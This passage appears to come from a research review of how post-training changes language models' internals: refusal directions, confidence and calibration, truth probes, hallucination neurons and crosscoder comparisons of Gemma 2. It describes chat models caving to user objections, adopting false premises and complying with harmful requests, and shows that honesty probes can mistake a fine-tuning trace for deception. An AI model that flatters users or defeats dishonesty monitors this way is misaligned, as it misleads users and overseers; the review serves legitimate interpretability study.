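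Reblitz-Richardson then followed the precursor through 13 checkpoints from the last stage of base training. The precursor settled into its final direction, with its cosine similarity to that direction rising from 0.93 to 1.0. It moved no closer to the refusal direction that post-training produced in the Instruct model, with a cosine similarity that stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

OLMo 3 acquired most of its directions for separating moral from neutral text in pretraining, and most of its refusal direction afterwards. The moral directions' similarity to those in the finished base model rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later stages left them there.

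The 13 checkpoints cover only the final 50 billion of about 6,080 billion tokens, less than 1% of base training. They can't show whether the precursor moved toward the refusal direction earlier, for instance when instruction data was added in mid-training. A low cosine also doesn't prove that a precursor has no effect. In the exploratory forum study of the same model, directions computed from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward predictably changed the Instruct model's refusals. The precursor may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless text, which post-training could then connect to refusing.

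*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared the released stages of a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, on 60 harmful requests. The base model refused few of them, while the SFT model and all later versions refused nearly all, so the main change came at SFT. A direction that measurably influenced refusal was present by SFT. Its influence was greater after DPO and RLVR, but its orientation had barely changed.

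The base model's result is partly a floor effect, since an intervention can't change refusals that seldom occur. Labunets also notes that the stages differ in data, objective and training history, so the comparison doesn't isolate what causes the change at any stage. It does show that a working direction first appears between the base model and the end of SFT. Similarly, crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 yield some refusal latents specific to the chat model.

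### Base models that already refuse

Some base models refuse much more often than OLMo 2 1B. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the base models it tested refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. It concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. A refusal direction taken from the chat model could also induce refusal in the base model.

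Du and colleagues found that transfer the other way, from base to chat, was limited. Cosine similarity is the same whichever model comes first, so it can't explain why a direction would work from chat to base but not the reverse. The explanation must involve the length of the directions or how each model responds to them.

The base models may have learned to refuse from other companies' chat models. Web text gathered after November 2022 contains many ChatGPT answers, including refusals, and the developers of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 have disclosed little about their training data. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT, didn't fit the pattern of chat training strengthening an existing refusal mechanism.

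Pythia 12B shows that a model can learn to refuse some requests without such data. Its training text, the Pile, also predates ChatGPT, yet the model refused 13% of harmful requests, according to an author's comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming to be unable to help. Human dialogues in which someone declines a request may be enough to teach a model what a refusal looks like.

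The prompt alone raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%, so a low rate in a base model doesn't show that the model can't refuse. It may just not be predicting an assistant's words. The OLMo results are compatible with this, because post-training can make refusal the default, and build most of the direction that controls it, in a model that could already refuse in the right context. How much of that direction post-training has to build probably depends on how many assistant dialogues the base model was trained on.

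### Confidence

A language model's confidence in a token is the probability it gives that token. Post-training changes this probability considerably, and Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons explain the change. These last-layer neurons affect how widely the model spreads its probability but have little effect on which token is most likely. They work through normalization, by shrinking or stretching all token scores together. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both scores gives 73% and 27%, so the model becomes less confident but the most likely token stays the same.

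Du and colleagues identified entropy neurons from the model's weights. They took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then selected the ten whose output varied least across the vocabulary. In the Llama and Mistral families, the base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The researchers concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

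The evidence suggests only that post-training hardly changed which neurons could adjust confidence. It may still have changed how strongly earlier layers activate them. Researchers could test this by holding the neurons' activity at a fixed level in the base and chat models and checking whether the gap in confidence remains. Du and colleagues didn't examine neurons whose activity signals that an answer is likely to be wrong, which are distinct from entropy neurons.

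Post-training greatly changed models' confidence in Laubrock's test of whether they can recognise AI-written German texts. For texts of the same class, the log-odds of the answers had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. The post-trained models gave more extreme answers even though they told the two classes apart less well on average.

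The post-trained models also reacted more strongly to the stated share of AI texts. When that share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds rise by ln 16, or about 2.77. Laubrock measured rises of 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. The size of the overreaction depended on how the prompt phrased the information, so these figures aren't fixed properties of the models.

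### Changed readout or changed representation

If a chat model answers correctly where its base model failed, post-training may have taught it something new, or the base model may have already represented the answer and post-training changed only how the model uses it to produce an output. Negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are a good way to distinguish these possibilities. The table gives Laubrock's sensitivities in standard deviations, where 0 is guessing and 4.54 is the highest possible value on the test.

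| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after SFT | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The probes read the activation from which the model produces its answer, and they separated true from false perfectly in all four base models. OLMo 2 used this information only weakly in its answers, and Apertus ranked the statements backwards. SFT corrected most of the problem in OLMo 2 and all of it in Apertus. Post-training could not improve the answers where the base model was already perfect, and it made them slightly worse in OLMo 3.

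In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the ability would therefore appear to emerge during SFT if measured by behaviour, but during base training if measured with a probe. For statements about diverse facts, post-training changed the answers little in most models. The base models' answers to these statements were already nearly as good as the probes, so the models had little information that their answers didn't already use.

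To find where the repair happens, Laubrock copied activations from the SFT model into the base model, either at the statement's tokens or at the tokens after it. If SFT changes only the readout, copying the statement's activations should have no effect. From about the middle of the network onward, the activations after the statement accounted for almost all of the repair, including 97% at layer 16 in OLMo 2 and 96% at layer 10 in Apertus.

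At lower layers, the results varied by model. The statement's own activations accounted for 82% of the repair at layer 12 of OLMo 2, but at most 23% at any layer of Apertus. The maximum was 45% and 19% in two Gemma 3 models, but these figures are less reliable because the base versions rarely gave either permitted answer. The large effect in OLMo 2 persisted when the statement came before the question, so having the question already in context does not fully explain it. SFT changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even though a probe could decode the truth perfectly before SFT.

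The results of the test with German texts pointed more clearly to the readout. Laubrock moved probes between base and post-trained models and found that they lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of sensitivity on the text itself, averaged across models. Where the model forms its answer, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the network.

A small amount of training was enough to redirect the readout. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts labelled as human-written or AI-written. After training with correct labels, the model's sensitivity was 2.18 on newspaper articles and 1.39 on textbook summaries from outside the training set. After training with random labels, it was −0.06 and 0.03.

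But correct labels also lowered sensitivity to −0.58 on short chat messages, where different features distinguish human from AI writing. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use features that worked for news rather than a general way to recognise AI text. The original SFT data may explain why post-training had helped with one task and not the other. A search of OLMo 2's 939,344 SFT conversations found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true and none to judge whether a text was written by AI.

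### The trace that fine-tuning leaves

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations regardless of the training data's content, and a probe meant to detect honesty can detect this change instead. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, demonstrated the problem in five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. She fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers. Probes trained to distinguish the "honest" and "dishonest" copies by their activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 within the first three layers of four models, and 0.9997 in Pythia-1.4B.

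As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Probes distinguished these copies with scores of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly just by detecting which training run the activations came from.

Probes on the untuned models scored 0.72 to 0.84, even though both classes of activations came from the same model. This much of the separation must therefore come from the text, and TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in wording as well as in truth.

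Zolfaghari argues that the honesty direction is largely separate from the fine-tuning trace, citing an average cosine below 0.05 between them. This is weak support because an ordinary cosine can show so little. Removing the trace's direction also raised the honesty probe's loss by 4% to 23%.

The honesty probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, which suggests that the probe depended heavily on wording. Yet in four of the models it still scored above 0.99 on exam questions from MMLU, which could happen if it were detecting a trace present on every input. Neither explanation accounts for both results, but the results show at least that the probe was not a reliable detector of dishonesty.

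This problem affects comparisons of true and false statements within one model much less. In the earlier toy model, the average activation is (4, 2) for true statements and (1, 3) for false ones. If fine-tuning adds (0, 5) to every activation, the averages become (4, 7) and (1, 8). Their difference is still (3, −1), so the trace cancels out.

However, the scores shift. With the direction (3, −1), the averages scored 10 and 0 before, and a cut-off of 5 separated them. They now score 5 and −5, so the old cut-off no longer works, although the direction is unchanged. A fall in accuracy after moving a probe may therefore reflect a shift in all activations rather than a change in how the model represents truth. AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no cut-off. Laubrock dealt with it by standardising each checkpoint's activations separately before moving the probes.

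## Neurons and features that signal a wrong or unknown answer

A model that can recognise a true statement may still be unable to answer a question. If it answers anyway, it may hallucinate, producing something plausible but false. Several teams have found neurons or directions whose activity differs between right and wrong answers, or between familiar and unfamiliar names. Most studied finished models, so the evidence about when these features appear in training is coarser than it is for features that track truth.

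### Measuring one neuron's contribution

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in single neurons. These are the units of a layer's feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. Each neuron adds its own vector of output weights to the block's output, multiplied by its activation. Its contribution at a token is

contribution = ‖a · w‖ / ‖h‖,

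where a is the neuron's activation (here a single number), w its output weights and h the block's whole output. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.4 to an output of length 20 has a contribution of 0.02. A very active neuron with tiny output weights gets a low score, because it hardly affects the layers above.

To get answers that were reliably right or wrong, Gao and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and kept a question only if all ten were correct or all ten were wrong with no refusals. This gave 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o marked the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name. The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response.

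Gao and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from all other tokens, including the answer tokens of correct responses. The loss included the penalty λ · Σ|θⱼ|, where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They chose λ based partly on the classifier's performance and partly on how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with those neurons silenced.

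### Detection in six chat models

The selected neurons made up between 10 and 350 of every million. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, roughly nine were selected. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the classifier's accuracy in percent, and the second is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. NQ-Open contains questions from web searches, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

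| Model | Neurons per million | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 350 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 10 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
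| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | **43.1 / 50.6** |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On real questions, the classifier using the selected neurons outperformed the one using random neurons by 7 to 20 points. On questions about invented entities, it did worse than both random neurons and chance in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the neurons as robust across all these settings.

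The high scores on invented entities may also reflect differences in wording. The only faithful response to a question about an invented medicine is to decline or to correct the question, so the classifier may be separating refusals from confident answers. That would explain how random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B. On TriviaQA, wrong answers probably concern more obscure subjects than right ones, so some of the neurons may respond to rare names.

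### Scaling the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model wrote its answers. They suspected that the neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. Making up an answer would be one example. They measured four others:

- **False premises:** how often the model answers a question built on a false assumption, such as one about a cat's feathers, without correcting it.
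- **Misleading context:** how often it adopts fabricated information supplied in the prompt.
- **Objections:** how often it drops a correct answer for a wrong one after the user doubts it and asks if it is sure.
- **Harmful requests:** how often it complies with them.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range. Some curves dipped, and in Gemma-3-4B, the rate of caving to objections rose and then fell.

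A shared mechanism could explain these results, but so could damage from amplifying the neurons, since a less competent model would also miss false premises and abandon correct answers. Gao and colleagues do not report amplifying random neurons by the same factor, or using a neutral follow-up remark like the one Huang and Cai use to distinguish yielding from instability. The misleading-context test is also a doubtful measure of over-compliance, because the model is prompted to answer from the supplied text.

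### The origin test

Gao and colleagues tested in two ways whether the neurons arose before chat training. First, they applied the classifiers trained on the chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and cut the output at the first line break. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, which doesn't require a classification threshold.

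AUROC was above 0.5 in all six base models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA in the Mistral models. The classifiers had never been fitted to a base model, so the same neurons must already have differed between right and wrong answers in the base models. But 0.5 is only chance level, and in the chat models, classifiers on random neurons were already 56% to 68% accurate on TriviaQA. Applying those random-neuron classifiers to the base models would have given a fairer baseline.

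The second test compared each neuron's weights before and after chat training. For the input weights (the up-projection) and the output weights (the down-projection), Gao and colleagues computed

change = 1 − cos(weights in base model, weights in chat model).

They put both changes on a common scale, averaged them and ranked all neurons from 0, the most changed, to 1, the least changed. Random neurons would average 0.5. The selected neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so they changed less than most neurons, though in some models the difference was small.

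A neuron's function can change even if its weights stay the same, because chat training can change how strongly earlier layers activate it, as with entropy neurons. The comparison also leaves out a third set of weights, the gate, which helps determine when the neuron activates.

Together, the tests are good evidence that chat training didn't create the hallucination signal. But no base–chat comparison can show when in pretraining the signal formed. The neurons could have acquired their role in the first billion tokens or the last, or from instruction data mixed in near the end. The tests also don't show when the neurons began to affect compliance, because Gao and colleagues scaled them only in chat models. A neuron might signal a likely error in the base model but affect compliance only after post-training.

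### Replications and criticisms

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the detection and scaling tests on the chat versions of Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma. Detection still worked. In Gemma, four to nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open.

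The particular neurons matter less than their name suggests. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had dropped. Retraining on resampled data changed much of the selection, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The weight comparison is also harder to interpret, because it used one of many possible selections.

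The causal evidence was weak. Silencing the neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. If the neurons drove hallucination, silencing them should have raised accuracy, but Cavus and colleagues count the drop from silencing as confirmation of a causal role. They didn't repeat the compliance tests or the origin test.

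Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that the classifiers transferred poorly between six domains in five chat models, with a mean AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. But several of the domains have little to do with recalling facts. Two of these are judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a "hallucination" is a wrong label. Their contribution formula also differs, since it keeps the activation's sign and doesn't divide by the block's total output. The two results are compatible if the neurons signal failed recall of facts rather than error in general.

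### Features for known and unknown names

A model may fail to recall a fact because it never learned about the person or thing in question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that distinguish entities the model knows from those it doesn't, in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned features, or latents. The dictionaries were trained on the base models, so the result helps show when these features appear in training.

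The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Each latent then received a score,

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it,

with the terms swapped for latents that detect unknown names. To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues took each one's lowest score across the four types and picked the latent for which this was highest. The best latents were in the middle layers. One activated on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

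They then steered the chat model with these base-model latents as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name latent made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the known-name latent made refusals slightly less common, and the model sometimes invented facts about a person it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

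The pushes were about twice the length of a normal activation, so they show what the direction can do when it dominates, but not how much it matters in ordinary use. A second intervention tests its ordinary role better. The researchers altered the weights so that no part of the chat model could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The unknown-name latent worked partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, from which those layers normally retrieve facts.

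Google had trained the chat models to decline some questions they couldn't answer, so post-training probably connected refusing to a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the model had learned by the end of base training. As with Gao and colleagues' findings, this doesn't establish when during base training the distinction appeared.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a latent that predicts mistakes before the answer begins, with an AUROC of 0.732. It activates on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. They found it in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, and didn't look for it in the base model, so it's unclear whether it existed before chat training.

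### Detecting an unknown name without refusing

A model can have such a signal and make little use of it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. Probes separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onward, yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering with the difference between the two sets' mean activations made it refuse less often.

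Part of this perfect score may come from the names themselves. The length of the name's initial vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of cases correctly. The weak steering seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' results in the same model. But Galeone and colleagues amplified a latent at layer 22 of 26, when the model may already have retrieved its answer, while Ferrando and colleagues' latents act on the name in the middle layers.

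Galeone and colleagues trace the gap between detecting and refusing to pretraining, but their evidence concerns only the output weights, which turn the last activation into token scores. From these weights they built an uncertainty direction, which points toward openers such as "Unfortunately" and away from ones such as "The", and a similar direction for refusal. The cosine between the two directions was 0.1197 in the base model and 0.1200 in the chat model. However, activations for real names scored higher on the uncertainty direction than those for invented names in the base model, and lower in the chat model. Post-training therefore changed how familiarity relates to cautious wording, even though the output weights stayed almost the same.

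A confidence signal can also affect whether a model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave the Gemma 3 27B chat model multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The model abstained less when steered toward high confidence and more when steered toward low confidence, using steering of at most 6% of a normal activation. They built the steering direction from trials that differed in the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, so it may represent a tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. They did not test any base models.

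### Calibration in base models

The probabilities a model gives its answers offer another measure of uncertainty. A model is calibrated if these match its success rate, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

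Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero.

Base models are often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 answers were Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. Across more than 650 tests on general knowledge and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters.

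Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673 without teaching it any new facts. Pretraining should therefore correct this kind of miscalibration, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. A model usually can't do this before reasoning step by step through a mathematics problem, and base models were indeed poorly calibrated in that setting.

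### What post-training does to calibration

Chat models were often overconfident in the same tests. The theory predicts that SFT should harm calibration less than the later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, because only SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this in one lineage built on Mistral-7B-v0.1. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was much worse.

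Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, had found nearly the opposite. Calibration worsened when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions, but did not worsen further when they then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The details of the training may explain the difference. They fine-tuned for three passes over a small dataset, and calibration error generally grew with each pass, as one would expect from overfitting. Calibration worsened most with synthetic instructions, and less when they trained only a few added weights. Their RLHF run also trained only a few added weights and started from a model that was already miscalibrated, so it had less room to make calibration worse.

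Other work agrees that chat models are worse calibrated but suggests different causes. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found Llama 2's base model well calibrated and its chat model more sensitive to how a question is phrased. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks whether the chat format is the cause, since earlier studies had tested chat models only in that format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning tends to worsen calibration when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that reward, guessing scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

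### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can also train models for calibration directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, most of them chat models, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. On topics held out from training, the correlation between the confidence the models stated in words and their accuracy (the probability they gave to the correct option) rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

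The two figures measure different things. The first comes from a number the model wrote, and the second from a linear probe trained together with small additions to the model's weights. Some of the information may already have been in the activations before this training, but in a form the models couldn't put into words. Training the same probe on the unmodified models would show how much was there.

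What the probe learned is more revealing than the size of the gain. Yax and colleagues compared its predictions with the model's consistency,

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. A model that gives a wrong option 97% and the other three 1% each has a consistency of about 0.88 but an accuracy of only 0.01. On held-out medical topics, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The probe gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong answer.

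Arithmetic showed the reverse, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.99, probably because the held-out problems closely resembled the training ones. When models trained on arithmetic moved to science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. Consistency also emerged earlier in this training, and a probe halfway through the network could still read it but lost most of the ability to track accuracy. The training seems to have taught the models to report how consistent their answers were and how often they were right on familiar topics, but it didn't give them a general way to notice confident mistakes.

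### Uncertainty across pretraining checkpoints

Few researchers have tracked uncertainty through pretraining. Zhu and colleagues did so in Pythia-1.4B, at steps 256 and 512 and then at intervals that roughly doubled up to step 143,000. On ordinary text, calibration improved very early and stayed good while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy stayed close to chance while expected calibration error (ECE) fell for most of the run. This may show only that the model became less confident overall, since a model that assigns 25% to each of four options is calibrated even though its accuracy is at chance.

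Their sweep measured output probabilities, so it can't show when the internal signals that Gao, Ferrando and their colleagues found first appeared. The entropy gap in Pythia-6.9B can't show this either, because it reflects whether the preceding text was true, not whether the model knows the answer. There is very little evidence on when a model first represents its own ignorance.

The public checkpoints of OLMo 3 would allow a direct test, but researchers would have to sort names into known and unknown again at every checkpoint, because a name that is unknown at 10 billion tokens may be familiar at a trillion. Elhelo and colleagues have already tracked when OLMo 3 7B learns each of 230 facts. Probing the subjects of those facts at the same checkpoints could show whether the familiarity signal appears before the model learns the fact, at the same time or afterward.

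## Gemma 2: separating features that chat training adds from those it inherits

The comparisons of base and chat models so far began with a property that researchers had chosen in advance, such as truth or a familiar name. A crosscoder instead learns a large set of features from the activations of both models, without labels, and researchers then check which features belong to only one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They found that the original way of training a crosscoder greatly overstates how many features chat training adds.

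### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer and token. This gives a pair of vectors, h_base and h_chat. An encoder reads both and computes one number, fⱼ, for each latent j. For any given token, nearly all of these numbers are zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same numbers:

rebuilt h_base = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ_base + constant

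rebuilt h_chat = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ_chat + constant

Each latent therefore has a single activation but two directions, one per model. In the original version, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, training minimises

loss = ½ ‖error_base‖ + ½ ‖error_chat‖ + μ · Σ fⱼ · ( ‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖ ),

where each error is the difference between the real and the rebuilt activation. The last term, the L1 penalty, makes it costly to use many latents, and μ sets the cost.

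If a latent helps to rebuild only one model's activations, its direction in the other model should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm,

relative norm = ½ · ( 1 + ( ‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖ ) / max( ‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖ ) ).

Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if this value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

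In a toy crosscoder with two latents and activations with two entries, latent A has the direction (2, 0) in both models. Latent B has the direction (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 3) in the chat model. On some token, A has an activation of 2 and B has an activation of 1, so the rebuilt activations are (4, 0) for the base model and (4, 3) for the chat model. If these match the real activations, both errors are zero. With μ at 0.04, about the value used for Gemma, the loss is then 0.04 × (2 × (2 + 2) + 1 × (0 + 3)), or 0.44. The relative norm is 0.5 for A, which is shared, and 1 for B, which is chat-only.

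### How the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents

A chat-only latent is meant to represent a feature that the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce one for a feature that both models have.

One of these, which they call complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 2 to the chat activation and one of length 0.5 to the base activation, and unrelated features leave a perpendicular error of length 10 in both. Rebuilding the feature in the chat model lowers the error from √104, or 10.198, to 10. This lowers the error term of the loss by 0.099 and adds 0.04 × 2, or 0.08, to the penalty, so the total loss falls. In the base model the error falls only from 10.012 to 10, which lowers the error term by 0.006 but raises the penalty by 0.02. Training therefore sets the base direction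 to zero, and the latent looks chat-only although the base model has the feature at a quarter of the strength.

The other artifact, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. In the toy example, latent A adds 2 × (2 + 2), or 8, to the sum in the penalty. Training could replace it with two latents, one with the direction (2, 0) in the base model only and one with the same direction in the chat model only. These rebuild the same activations and add 2 × 2 + 2 × 2, which is also 8. The loss is the same either way, so a feature that both models share can end up split into a base-only latent and a chat-only one.

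### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To expose such cases, Minder and colleagues take the chat direction of a suspect latent and find the multiple of it that best fits the base activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖ β · f(x) · d_chat − h_base(x) ‖².

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat activations and divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature on the tokens where the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

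For a latent that is either on or off and has a direction of length 1, β is the feature's average strength over the tokens where the latent is on. Suppose a latent is on for 100 tokens. The chat model has the feature at strength 3 on all of them, and the base model has it at strength 3 on only 20. The averages are 3 and 0.6, so the ratio of base to chat is 0.2. The ratio would be the same if the base model had the feature at strength 0.6 on all 100 tokens, so a low ratio could mean that the feature is rarer in the base model or that it is weaker there.

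Minder and colleagues call this method latent scaling. To identify which artifact is present, they fit β separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error. After complete shrinkage, the feature remains in the base model's error, which raises the error ratio. After latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature, which raises the reconstruction ratio. A chat-only latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

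They also trained crosscoders with the BatchTopK rule, which doesn't penalise the lengths of the directions. It ranks latents by fⱼ · (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖) across a whole batch of tokens and keeps an average of 100 per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a small base direction to zero. Splitting a shared feature in two uses up two of the limited places, so training favours the shared latent.

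Both Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 latents and used activations from the middle of the network on a mixture of web text and chat logs. The table also includes two pairs of Llama models and two cases in which developers trained a finished model further. "False" latents are those with a latent scaling ratio above 0.6, which indicates that they were substantially present in the earlier model.

| Models compared | Later-model-only latents, L1 | Of these, false | Later-model-only latents, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
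|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma make up less than 0.2% of the dictionary, while 62,373 latents are shared. However, 134 is not the number of features that chat training added. When Minder and colleagues ignored the relative norm and counted latents by their scaling ratios, 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The L1 penalty therefore hid real differences and also produced false ones.

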